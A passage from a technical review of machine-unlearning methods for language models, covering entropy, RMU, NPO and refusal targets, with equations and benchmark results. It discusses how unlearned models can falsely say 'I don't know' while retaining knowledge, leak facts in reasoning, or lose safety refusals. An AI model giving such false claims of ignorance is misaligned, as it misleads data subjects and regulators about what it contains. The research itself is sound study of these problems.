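| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.90 | 7% |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0% |
| Maximum entropy | 0.49 | 0.93 | 49% |

Maximum entropy scores best on these measures by a wide margin, but it can make a model produce gibberish. On TOFU, Yuan and colleagues asked a model for the occupations of one removed author's parents after each pass over the data. After the first pass, the model still answered correctly. After the second, it produced word fragments that included "asdfghjkl", the middle row of letters on a keyboard. From the third pass on, its output mixed fragments of Latin and Cyrillic script.

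A model can pass TOFU's main test, forget quality, while writing gibberish. Forget quality was 0.29 after the second pass, which counts as indistinguishable from a retrained model, and below 10⁻¹² after every other pass. The probability of the true answer was falling throughout, and at the second pass it happened to be near the retrained model's level.

Forget efficacy doesn't penalise gibberish either. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, retested the same methods with a score that also counts the variety of tokens in the reply. Like TOFU's model utility, this score is a harmonic mean. These are the results for removing 20 TOFU authors, as percentages:

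| Method | Yuan and colleagues' score | Zare Zade and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 93.5 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 76.7 | 73.0 |
| Maximum entropy | 94.9 | 46.0 |

The other components were mostly high in Yuan and colleagues' runs, so the drops probably reflect replies that repeat the same few tokens. When every token has nearly the same probability, tiny differences determine which one the model outputs, and it can output the same one repeatedly.

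### RMU and random activations

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, applies the random target inside the network. It is the method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP. As a language model reads a text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, its activations. RMU picks one layer and trains the weights in and just before it with the loss

$$\big\|h_{\theta'}(x_f) - c\,u\big\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\big\|h_{\theta'}(x_r) - h_{\theta}(x_r)\big\|^2$$

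where h is the activation for a token at that layer. On hazardous text x_f, the activation moves towards c·u, a fixed random direction u multiplied by a constant c. On ordinary text x_r, it stays where the original model had it.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes how to generate u: draw each entry at random between 0 and 1, then scale the vector to length 1. Since no entry is negative, u is less random than a direction chosen uniformly from all possible ones. Two vectors made this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, compared with roughly zero for two uniformly chosen directions.

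RMU's loss specifies an activation but no text. If training succeeds, the later layers receive nearly the same vector for every token of a virology question. Their original training never included such input, and they turn it into whatever their weights happen to produce. Zare Zade and colleagues count RMU among the methods with a preset target, and they write that methods with and without one often end in gibberish. On a multiple-choice test, such output looks like guessing, which fits Zephyr-7B's near-chance score on WMDP's biology questions after RMU.

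Two variants change the target. Adaptive RMU replaces the constant c with a multiple of the original activation's length, so the target scales with the activations at the chosen layer. The other variant adds a random noise vector to the original activation, so the target still contains the original information.

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes these perturbations for ignoring which features of the activation carry the hazardous knowledge. Harmless and hazardous knowledge overlap inside a network, so a perturbation that does not distinguish between features is likely to affect both. That would explain Zephyr-7B's steep losses in virology and computer security.

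### Why gradient ascent never settles

Gradient ascent, which has no target, minimises log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true answer. This loss has no lowest value, because halving p_y lowers it by another 0.69 however small p_y already is.

The trouble is easiest to see for a single token. The network gives each token k a score z_k, and the probabilities are

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

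Differentiating log p_y with respect to the scores gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1-p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_k} = -p_k \quad (k \neq y)$$

Ordinary training raises p_y, so the factor 1 − p_y shrinks and learning slows down as the model learns the answer. Ascent lowers p_y, so the same factor grows, and the push rises from 0.1 at p_y = 0.9 to 0.99 at p_y = 0.01. The push is strongest when the model gives the answer almost no probability, and it stays that strong for as long as training continues.

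The second derivative above shows that each update raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. Suppose the true token has probability 0.90, a second token 0.09 and a third 0.01. The second token's score then rises nine times as fast as the third's, its lead grows, and eventually it takes nearly all the probability, whether or not it is a sensible reply. Because all prompts share the same weights, the token may also become more likely on prompts where it doesn't belong. After Yuan and colleagues removed ten authors from a model with gradient ascent, the model correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then repeated the word "work" over and over.

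Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they removed two TOFU authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then dropped drastically. A developer could stop at the peak, but its timing varied with no clear pattern.

### How NPO slows the push

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization, a common way to train chatbots on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO treats the forget-set answer as the rejected one and leaves out the preferred one. Let r be the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original. The loss is

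$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\big(1 + r^{\beta}\big)$$

As r shrinks, the loss approaches zero and can go no lower. Differentiating it gives the gradient of log p_y, exactly as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight

$$w = \frac{2\,r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

The weight is 1 at the start and fades as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues use:

| Probability of the answer relative to the original (r) | Weight w |
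|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.18 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.02 |

These are probabilities of whole answers, so the numbers are less extreme than they look. For an answer of 20 tokens, r = 10⁻²⁰ means that each token has become ten times less likely on average. As β approaches zero, the slowing effect disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of updates, whereas NPO moves them in proportion to its logarithm. Ten times as many updates therefore move the weights ten times as far under ascent, but eventually add only a fixed distance under NPO.

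On TOFU, NPO with a retain loss was the only tested method that removed 20 authors with a forget quality above 0.05 while largely preserving the model's utility. With more weight on the retain loss, its forget quality exceeded 0.05 even after removing 180 of the 200 authors.

The retain loss also improved forgetting. As Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2, forget quality rose along with utility, then fell at higher weights. They suggest that training on the retained authors preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts, so the model fills a familiar sentence with a wrong name or date. If so, the retain set supplies the replacement that the forget loss does not specify.

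This also explains how a model trained with NPO can still produce nonsense. NPO slows the drift away from the original model but doesn't control its direction, and a weak retain loss doesn't control it either. After removing ten authors with NPO, Yuan and colleagues asked how many novels a retained author had published. The model produced the answer five instead of nine, then listed the same titles twice.

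Repeated unlearning requests make this worse. Yuan and colleagues removed two authors at a time over ten rounds, and NPO's utility fell to nearly zero within a few rounds. Each round treated the latest model as the new "original", so r went back to 1 and no longer held back the updates. Measuring every round against the very first model stabilised the results, but a developer would then have to keep that model, which still contains all the removed material.

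### The average prediction as a target for classifiers

If the uniform target is unlike anything a normal model would output, a more ordinary-looking distribution might work better. PURGE, the method of Jawandhia and colleagues, uses the original model's average prediction over the retain set:

$$p_r = \frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{x\in D_r} p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$$

In one experiment, researchers removed the airplane class from a CIFAR-10 classifier several times, changing only the forget objective each time. The last column shows how well an attacker can distinguish airplane photographs used in training from new ones. A score of 0.5 means the attacker is guessing, and 0.25 is as revealing as 0.75 because the attacker can reverse each answer.

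| Forget objective | Airplanes recognised | Other training images recognised | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average retained prediction | 8.4% | 96.3% | 0.496 |
| Uniform | 12.0% | 93.9% | 0.469 |
| Gradient ascent | 52.6% | 97.0% | 0.250 |
| Gradient ascent, trained longer | 0.0% | 93.7% | 0.243 |

The average prediction beats the uniform target in every column, but the margins are small and most of the experiments used a single random seed.

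The paper's explanation is also doubtful. Jawandhia and colleagues describe p_r as the model's natural pattern of confusion, like that of a retrained model. But CIFAR-10 has equally many images in each class, and the original model classifies almost all its training images correctly. The average p_r must therefore be close to one ninth for each of the nine retained classes and almost zero for "airplane". This is essentially the uniform target without the removed class. Because it is the same for every photograph, it can't teach the model to mistake an airplane over the sea for a ship. The results are better evidence for leaving the removed class out of the target than for imitating a retrained model.

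The network's internal features support the same conclusion. Their distance from a retrained model's features was 413 with the uniform target, 196 with the average prediction and 102 with gradient ascent.

PURGE appears to lose less accuracy than its paper suggests. The paper reports a test accuracy of 84.5% for PURGE and 93.5% for SalUn. PURGE's figure includes the airplane photographs, which an unlearned model is meant to get wrong. SalUn's figure must exclude them, because they make up a tenth of the test images and a model that gets them wrong can't score above about 90%. On the other nine classes, PURGE's accuracy works out to 93.0%.

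### Raising entropy only where the fact is

In "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only the title reveals the fact. Zare Zade and colleagues tested how well such words can be separated from the rest of a sentence by blurring a model's attention, so that each token drew more evenly on the text before it. The probability of factual words fell much more sharply than that of grammatical words such as "is" and "the". Their method trains the model to match its blurred version on the forget set, and scored 78.7 on the test where maximum entropy scored 46.0.

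KARU, the method of Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, raises entropy only at the tokens that carry the fact. A program that recognises names finds these tokens in advance. They make up about 10% of the model's replies on RWKU, a benchmark about real people. The added loss is

$$-\sum_{t}\,\mathbb{1}[\,y_t \text{ carries the fact}\,]\;H(P_t)$$

where the indicator 𝟙 is 1 at those positions and 0 everywhere else. To save computation, Xu and colleagues calculate the entropy from the most likely tokens only, so in practice the loss spreads probability among the leading candidates.

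They also measured how uncertain a model is when it doesn't know something. At the tokens that carry the fact, the average entropy was 1.42 for real facts and 3.96 for invented ones the model could never have seen. An entropy of 1.42 corresponds to an even choice among about 4 tokens, and 3.96 to one among about 52. A uniform target would require an even choice among all 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, which is far more uncertainty than the model shows about facts it doesn't know.

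KARU uses reinforcement learning to penalize each token that carries the removed fact and reward each token of a refusal. Xu and colleagues added its parts one at a time under two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The scores are ROUGE-L recall percentages, which should be low for removed facts and high for neighbouring ones.

| Algorithm | Parts included | Removed facts | Removed facts, adversarial prompts | Neighbouring facts |
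|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token rewards | 27.7 | 39.0 | 63.9 |
| PPO | + entropy term | 24.0 | 26.8 | 61.6 |
| PPO | + extra practice on neighbours | 23.7 | 32.5 | 67.7 |
| GRPO | Token rewards | 25.6 | 36.2 | 70.4 |
| GRPO | + entropy term | 22.1 | 31.5 | 65.3 |
| GRPO | + extra practice on neighbours | 22.6 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

The entropy term helped most against adversarial prompts, where it cut leakage by 12 points under PPO and 5 under GRPO. It also lowered scores on neighbouring facts by 2 to 5 points. Extra training on those facts restored the scores but undid part of the gain against adversarial prompts.

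KARU starts from a model already trained to refuse and keeps rewarding refusals, so it presumably refuses most questions about a removed person. The ablation shows only what extra entropy adds to this refusal training, so it leaves open what a model would write if raised entropy at those few tokens were its only replacement target.

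## Refusal in language models

An unlearned model can respond to questions about a removed author with "I don't know", a reply that people are used to and that contains none of the true answer. A chatbot that responds with gibberish is plainly broken. Developers can train the model to refuse by fine-tuning it on refusals, by teaching it to prefer a refusal to the true answer, or by shifting its activations into a region where it already declines to answer. The main difficulty with all three methods is keeping the model from refusing questions it should still answer.

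### Fine-tuning on refusals

The simplest method pairs every question in the forget set with a refusal and trains on the pairs as if they were ordinary examples. Yuan and colleagues use 100 templates along the lines of "I don't know" and draw one at random each time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f,\; y'\in D_{\text{IDK}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]$$

Here y′ is the refusal and D_IDK is the set of templates. This is the forget term most methods share, with a refusal as the target. The term doesn't include the true answer, so training lowers that answer's probability only as a side effect.

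Training a model to refuse can have little effect on the probability of the true answer's tokens, because the refusal only has to be more likely at the start of the reply. Once the model has written "I don't", the rest of the refusal follows. Yuan and colleagues measured the probability of each token in the true answer, given the question and the answer's earlier tokens. After they used their best refusal method to remove ten TOFU authors, the model's replies shared almost no words with the true answers (a ROUGE score of 0.03). But the average token of the true answer still had a probability of 0.71, compared with 0.02 after maximum entropy training.

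### Preferring the refusal to the true answer

Direct preference optimization (DPO), from which NPO derives, uses both replies. The refusal is the preferred reply y⁺ and the true answer is the rejected reply y⁻:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_{\theta'}(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\theta}(y^+\mid x)} \;-\; \beta\log\frac{p_{\theta'}(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\theta}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

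where θ is the original model, θ′ is the copy in training and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely than it was in the original model, and also when the true answer becomes less likely.

DPO penalises the true answer directly, but this lowered the answer's probability only modestly compared with refusal fine-tuning. After Yuan and colleagues removed ten authors, using the same retain loss for both methods, the true answer's tokens had an average probability of 0.49 with DPO and 0.60 with refusal fine-tuning.

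Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) chose DPO in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* partly because training a model to refuse discourages it from inventing an answer. In a model that had learned about the TOFU authors in English, a score for how well its replies matched the true answers fell from 93 to 3 after this training. They conclude that the training suppressed the knowledge without erasing it.

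The terminology is a trap for anyone comparing papers, since several use "preference optimization" for plain refusal fine-tuning with a retain term.

### LUNAR

Chat models already decline some questions. They refuse harmful requests, and recent models also reply that they don't know when asked about things that don't exist, such as the capital of a country whose name is a string of symbols. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses this behaviour by shifting the activations for forget-set questions towards the activations that such prompts produce.

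It first computes the average difference between the two groups. In the notation of *TULIP* (2026), a later unlearning paper,

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\text{ref}}}\big[a^{\text{ref}}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big[a^{\text{ref}}(x)\big]$$

where a^ref(x) is the original model's activation at a chosen layer and D_ref is a set of prompts that the model already declines. Training then minimises

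$$\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\big\|a(x_f) - a^{\text{ref}}(x_f) - c\,r\big\| \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big\|a(x_r) - a^{\text{ref}}(x_r)\big\|$$

The first term moves each forget-set activation by c·r from its original position, where c sets the size of the shift. The second term keeps the activations for retain-set questions unchanged.

Suppose an activation has two dimensions, the forget-set questions average (4, 1), and the declined prompts average (1, 3). Subtracting the first average from the second gives r = (−3, 2). With c = 1, a question at (5, 1) should move to (2, 3) and another at (3, 1) should move to (0, 3). The two questions stay the same distance apart, whereas RMU would send both to the same random point. Later layers in a LUNAR model therefore still receive the differences between questions, which may be why its refusals make sense in context.

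Shen and colleagues give an example from PISTOL, a dataset of invented contracts. Asked for the effective date of a contract between two companies, the LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date and named both companies. A DPO model replied that it wasn't sure what the user was asking. The retrained model made up a date, although Shen and colleagues describe their aim as imitating a retrained model that openly states it can't answer.

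LUNAR usually trains a single weight matrix, the last one in a layer's feed-forward block. Since that matrix is a linear map, the best new weights can be computed exactly, much as they are in UCE for image models. Shen and colleagues use gradient steps instead, because the exact solution requires inverting a very large matrix.

The choice of layer affects the reason the model gives for not answering. If the declined prompts were harmful requests, the model might refuse to answer a question about a contract by saying it is dangerous. To avoid this, Shen and colleagues choose the layer that produces replies most like an apology for lacking the information and least like a refusal on grounds of harm. For models with no safety training, they wrote 200 questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws with GPT-4's help.

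### Why refusals spread

In TOFU, questions about removed authors look just like questions about retained ones. The model can lower the forget loss by learning which authors to refuse to discuss or by learning to refuse questions in general, which is easier. The retain loss is supposed to prevent general refusal.

Ordinary training on the retain set was too weak for this. The table gives Yuan and colleagues' model utility, which combines several measures of how well the model answers questions it should still answer. The last column shows the results when their answer preservation loss replaces the ordinary retain loss.

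| What was removed | Refusal fine-tuning | DPO | Refusal fine-tuning with answer preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TOFU authors | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 10 TOFU authors | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 20 TOFU authors | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 20 real people | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

The original model scored 0.61 in the test with real people. The zero scores partly reflect the use of a harmonic mean, but the models had also stopped answering. After refusal fine-tuning on ten authors, the model's ROUGE score was 0.01 on retained authors and zero on general facts, so it wouldn't say where the Eiffel Tower is. The knowledge was mostly still there, since the average token of the true answer had a probability of 0.74 for retained authors.

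Yuan and colleagues explain that the usual retain losses hold up the probability of the true answer but do nothing specifically to hold down the probability of a refusal. Their answer-preservation loss does both. For a retain-set question x with true answer y and a randomly chosen refusal y′, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)$$

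This resembles DPO with the roles reversed, since here the true answer should beat the refusal. It also needs no copy of the original model. Its gradient is

$$W\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log p_\theta(y'\mid x) - \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad W = \frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

so each update makes the refusal less likely and the true answer more likely. The weight W grows as refusals start to spread. With β = 0.1, it is 0.01 when the true answer is 10²⁰ times as likely as the refusal, 0.09 when it is 10¹⁰ times as likely, and 0.5 when the two are equally likely.

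On TOFU, the two versions of refusal fine-tuning used the same learning rate and number of passes over the data, so the recovery in utility from 0.00 to 0.75 is good evidence that the new retain loss helps. With ten authors removed, forget efficacy (where 1 is best) fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.75. Adding answer preservation to DPO also restored utility, to 0.72, but forget efficacy dropped from about 0.82 to 0.55.

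Over-refusal also depends on how much of the model the developer trains. When Yuan and colleagues trained only a small add-on to the weights, plain refusal fine-tuning on 10 authors kept utility at 0.75, but forget efficacy was 0.26, so the model mostly kept answering. With 20 authors, the model learned to refuse, but utility fell to 0.43. With answer preservation, the add-on scored well on both utility and forget efficacy for 10 and 20 authors.

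The retain loss works best on data that resembles the retain set. After a model unlearned 20 real people, its accuracy on the short factual questions of TriviaQA fell from 51% to 34% even with answer preservation, and to 25% without it. Yuan and colleagues suspect that TriviaQA's format is too similar to that of the forget set.

Repeated unlearning requests exposed a similar weakness. When Yuan and colleagues removed 20 authors at a time, the model's utility fell to nearly zero by the ninth round, when only 20 authors were left to train on. The model could still answer questions about those 20, and most of the loss was on questions about real authors and general facts. Adding unrelated instructions to the retain set largely prevented this loss.

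### JensUn and the first updates

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, blame part of the damage on the first few updates. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to reply "No idea" but measures the distance to that target with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

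Unlike the KL divergence, this is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The forget loss for one question is

$$\sum_t \mathrm{JSD}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y^*_{<t})\;\big\|\;\delta_{y^*_t}\big)$$

where y* is "No idea", repeated until it is as long as the true answer, and δ puts a probability of 1 on the right token of y* at each position. The retain loss is the same divergence between the new model's predictions and the original's on retain-set questions.

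Singh and colleagues calculate the gradient of each loss with respect to the model's token scores and sum the absolute values. If q is the probability of the next refusal token, the sum is 2(1 − q) for the usual loss, −log q, and q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) for JensUn's loss.

| Probability of the refusal token (q) | Push from the usual loss | Push from JensUn's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.01 |
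| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

At the start of training, "No idea" is a very unlikely reply, so the usual loss has its strongest effect on the model. A retain loss that compares the new model with the original has no effect at that point, because the two are still identical. The model therefore changes a lot before the retain loss begins to protect it, and in Singh and colleagues' runs its general quality never fully recovered. The effect of JensUn's forget loss is weak at first and grows along with that of the retain loss.

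They tested this on real but obscure facts about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed on all 15 rewordings of the question, both when asked alone and when asked after some retained questions with their answers. For general instructions, the win rate measures how often a judge preferred the unlearned model's replies to the original model's, with ties counting as half.

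| Method | Removed facts answered | Retained facts answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 60.1% | 0.50 |
| DPO | 32% | 54.3% | 0.42 |
| "No idea" with KL divergence | 1% | 51.3% | 0.36 |
| "No idea" with JensUn's loss | 0% | 56.0% | 0.48 |

The last two rows share a target, so the target can't explain the difference between them. The learning rates differed, because Singh and colleagues tuned each method separately. Some of the collateral damage, such as over-refusal, that papers attribute to refusal as a target may come from the loss used to train it.

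JensUn still caused some refusals on neighbouring topics. Singh and colleagues generated 4,000 replies to questions on these topics, and about 4.2% were refusals (3.4%) or repeated fragments of one (0.8%), though the exact phrase "No idea" never appeared. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for those close to the Cod Wars. The questions were reworded from the retain set used to train JensUn, so refusals may well be more common on neighbouring questions that were not used in training.

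The exact wording of the target doesn't seem to matter much. When Singh and colleagues changed only the wording, from "No idea" to "Don't know that", the model again gave none of the removed facts. Its win rate was 0.44, but they measured it on 100 prompts, too few to distinguish it from 0.48.

Forgetting was less complete when ten famous people were removed from another model, using paragraphs about them as the forget set. The model still answered 6% of direct questions and 16% of fill-in-the-blank questions, and these rates rose to 17% and 20% when 20 people were removed. In the ten-person test, plain refusal fine-tuning barely lowered the rates, from 79% and 91% in the original model to 75% and 89%.

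### Refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of steps before the final answer. If training changes only the answer, the model may name the author's birthplace in its reasoning and then reply that it doesn't know.

Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, added written reasoning to TOFU's questions to measure this. They fine-tuned a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on the result and then compared three refusal targets:

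- Answer IDK replaces the final answer with a refusal and leaves the reasoning out of the loss.
- Direct IDK puts "I don't know" in place of both the reasoning and the answer.
- Reasoned IDK trains on new reasoning, written by GPT-4o, that works on the question, grows hesitant and ends without an answer.

The forgetting scores below run from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that nothing of the removed material is left.

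| Target | Utility, 2 authors removed | Forgotten in answers | Forgotten in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer IDK | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Direct IDK | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Reasoned IDK | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Refusing only in the final answer hid the answers well but left the removed facts almost untouched in the reasoning. When Yoon and colleagues removed ten authors, the reasoning score fell to 0.004. Anyone who can read the reasoning can still find the removed facts in it, so the reasoning needs its own target.

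Reasoned IDK had the best average of the three scores but lost some utility. It lost that lead as the forget set grew. With 20 authors removed, it scored 0.39 on answers and 0.18 on reasoning, and gradient ascent on the reasoning alone had a better average (0.45 against 0.40). Forcing the model to skip its reasoning could also bring back removed answers. These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and from reasoning that GPT-4o wrote, so they are better evidence of the problem than of which refusal to use.

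If unlearning is incomplete, Reasoned IDK teaches the model to express confusion about a concept it still partly retains. This makes the model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to the knowledge it contains.

### The loss of safety refusals

A model trained to refuse more can end up refusing fewer harmful requests. A 2026 test of six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct included one trained on refusals with answer preservation to remove WMDP's hazardous biology. That version refused 0% of a standard set of harmful requests, while the original model refused 98%.

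The answer-preservation loss may be the cause, since it trains the model not to refuse questions in the retain set, and this could carry over to harmful requests. Another possibility is that almost any fine-tuning would have weakened the earlier safety training. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't include a model trained with the same method without answer preservation, or one given the same amount of training on harmless text.

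It is also a single checkpoint with weak general performance. It scored 47% on MMLU, whereas an RMU version of the same model scored about 62%. RMU also lowered the refusal rate, so the problem may not be specific to refusal targets, although a variant of RMU left the rate at 98%. A different learning rate or retain set might have preserved the safety refusals. Still, the result is reason enough to check them after any unlearning, since neither WMDP nor MMLU would show the loss.

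### Whether "I don't know" is true

The main argument for refusal is that it doesn't mislead the user about the subject, as a retrained model often does. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the answers of TOFU's retrained model to questions about the removed authors, and it classified 74% of the answers as hallucinations, meaning direct answers that contradicted the facts. If the author were real, people might believe and repeat such an answer, and to correct it the author might have to disclose the very facts they wanted removed.

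The objection is that "I don't know" is itself a claim, and may be false. Maini and colleagues asked early on how anyone could tell whether the information is gone when a model abstains. The probability of 0.71 for the average token of the true answer suggests that much of the information remained in that case.

The clearest case is *CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026), which leaves the model unchanged. It stores each removal request as an embedding and compares every new prompt with the stored ones. If the closest match is similar enough, the system returns a refusal from a fixed list. Otherwise, the model answers as usual. Requests take effect immediately and the system barely affects other answers, but the model still contains everything the system withholds. The list includes "I don't know", which is false as a description of what the model contains, and "I can't answer that question",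 which fairly describes what the system will do.

If an unlearned model says "I don't know" but still has the knowledge, it does little harm to someone who wanted an author's birthplace and can look it up elsewhere. But the author who asked for the removal, or a regulator checking on their behalf, could wrongly conclude that the data are gone. For them, this false refusal may be worse than no refusal, because an answer would have shown that the data remain.

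A developer can avoid a false claim of ignorance by training the model to refuse with a sentence such as "I can't discuss this person". This sentence is true whether or not the model still has the knowledge, though it is a stronger hint that someone asked for a removal. Singh and colleagues' change of wording suggests that such a refusal might work just as well in training, but both phrases they tried were claims of ignorance.

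## Generic or invented answers in language models

After unlearning, a model can still answer a question fluently without giving the true answer. For example, it can name another town when asked where a removed author was born. Developers can train the model towards a specific invented fact or towards generic text, which is what it might write if it had never heard of the author. Because this training doesn't teach the model to refuse, the model should be less likely to start refusing other questions.

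### How "Who's Harry Potter?" builds its targets

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) used generic text to remove the Harry Potter books from a chat version of Llama-2-7B. They had first considered gradient ascent, which would lower the probability of the books' text, but most words in the books have little to do with Harry Potter. Lowering the probability of "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" would mostly damage the model's handling of "my name is", and lowering the probability of "Ron" after "Harry Potter's two best friends are" would just promote "Hermione".

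Their method instead estimates, for every token in the books, what a model that had never read them would have predicted:

1. A copy of the model trains further on the books and on synthetic discussions of them. It then completes even "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione.
2. GPT-4 lists distinctive terms from the books and suggests a generic replacement for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Jon" for Harry. The final list has about 1,500 terms.
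3. The original model reads each passage with the generic terms in place and scores every possible next token.
4. The further-trained copy reads the passage as written. Wherever it scores a token higher than the original model did in step 3, the method subtracts five times the difference.
5. The token with the highest remaining score becomes the target. The original model then trains on the unaltered passages with these targets, for about 150 updates.

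If x is the passage as written and x̃ is the passage with generic terms, the score for each token is

$$z_{\text{generic}} = z_{\text{orig}}(\tilde x) - \alpha\,\max\big(0,\; z_{\text{copy}}(x) - z_{\text{orig}}(\tilde x)\big), \qquad \alpha = 5$$

Take the words "Harry Potter studies", with invented scores for four possible next tokens:

| Next token | Original model, real names | Original model, generic names | Further-trained copy, real names | Final score |
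|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 | −5.0 |
| at | 6.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 | −3.8 |
| the | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| law | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Changing the name lowers the score for "magic", but "magic" still has the highest score, perhaps because the passage also mentions wands. The copy scores "magic" 2.0 higher than the original did, so the method subtracts 10 from its score. The copy scores "the" and "law" lower than the original did, so the method leaves their scores unchanged, and "the" becomes the target. In the actual experiment, the probability of "magic" after these three words fell from 22% to zero within 120 updates, while the probability of "the" rose from 9% to 57%.

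Swapping names can also teach the model to change people's names halfway through a sentence. In the passage "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", for example, the target for the last word is "Jon". Eldan and Russinovich reduced this problem by leaving repeated names out of the loss.

### Its results and later tests

In 2023 the results looked very good. Eldan and Russinovich gave the model 300 prompts based on passages from the Harry Potter books and scored how much knowledge of the story its completions showed. Unlearning reduced the score from 0.29 to 0.007, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell only from 57.7% to 55.7%. The unlearning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for the model's original training.

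Both sources of targets contributed. Subtracting the copy's scores without changing any names had no effect on how the model completed basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are". Changing the names without the subtraction could lower familiarity as much as using both, but it reduced accuracy on HellaSwag to 54%.

The targets are generic for each token, but the resulting sentences can be specific. When asked who Harry Potter is, the unlearned model said he was a British actor, writer and director. It said his two best friends were "a talking cat and a dragon".

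Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools, and released the model so that others could look for more. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) found that the model still gave facts about Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape when asked in Russian. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) also concluded that removing the knowledge was harder than reported. *I'm not familiar with the name Harry Potter* showed that simple prompting could match fine-tuning on unlearning tests. Because prompting doesn't change the weights, good scores on those tests can't show that the knowledge is gone.

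The method also suits novels better than most other text. Eldan and Russinovich point out that the books are full of unusual names, which make the tokens to replace easy to find. A textbook has fewer unusual names, and much of what it teaches is ideas.

### Averaging over twenty names

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, adapted the method to real people. To remove the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, they replace his name in the text with another person's and record the original model's predictions. They made three changes:

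- An added instruction tells the model to use what it knows about the other person, in case the rest of the text still describes Wattenbach.
- Wherever the other person's name appears in the predictions, they change it back to "Wattenbach", which stops the unlearned model from switching subjects partway through.
- They repeat this with 20 different names and train towards the average of the 20 predictions.

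One paper tested an unlearning method by removing a model's knowledge of 100 people with Wikipedia pages, leaving out celebrities because too much other text mentions them. More than 90% of the unlearned model's answers to questions about the removed people stated that the information was unavailable, although the model had not been trained on refusals.

Averaging over names is the main reason the target favors "I don't know" over an invented birthplace. Suppose that for each of the 20 names the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a different town and 0.1 to some form of "I don't know". After averaging, each town has 0.045 and "I don't know" still has 0.1, which makes it the most likely answer. With only one name, the target would give 0.9 to a single false birthplace. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, using more names steadily reduced invented answers. But on TOFU, using a single name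 came closer to the retrained model, which makes more confident guesses.

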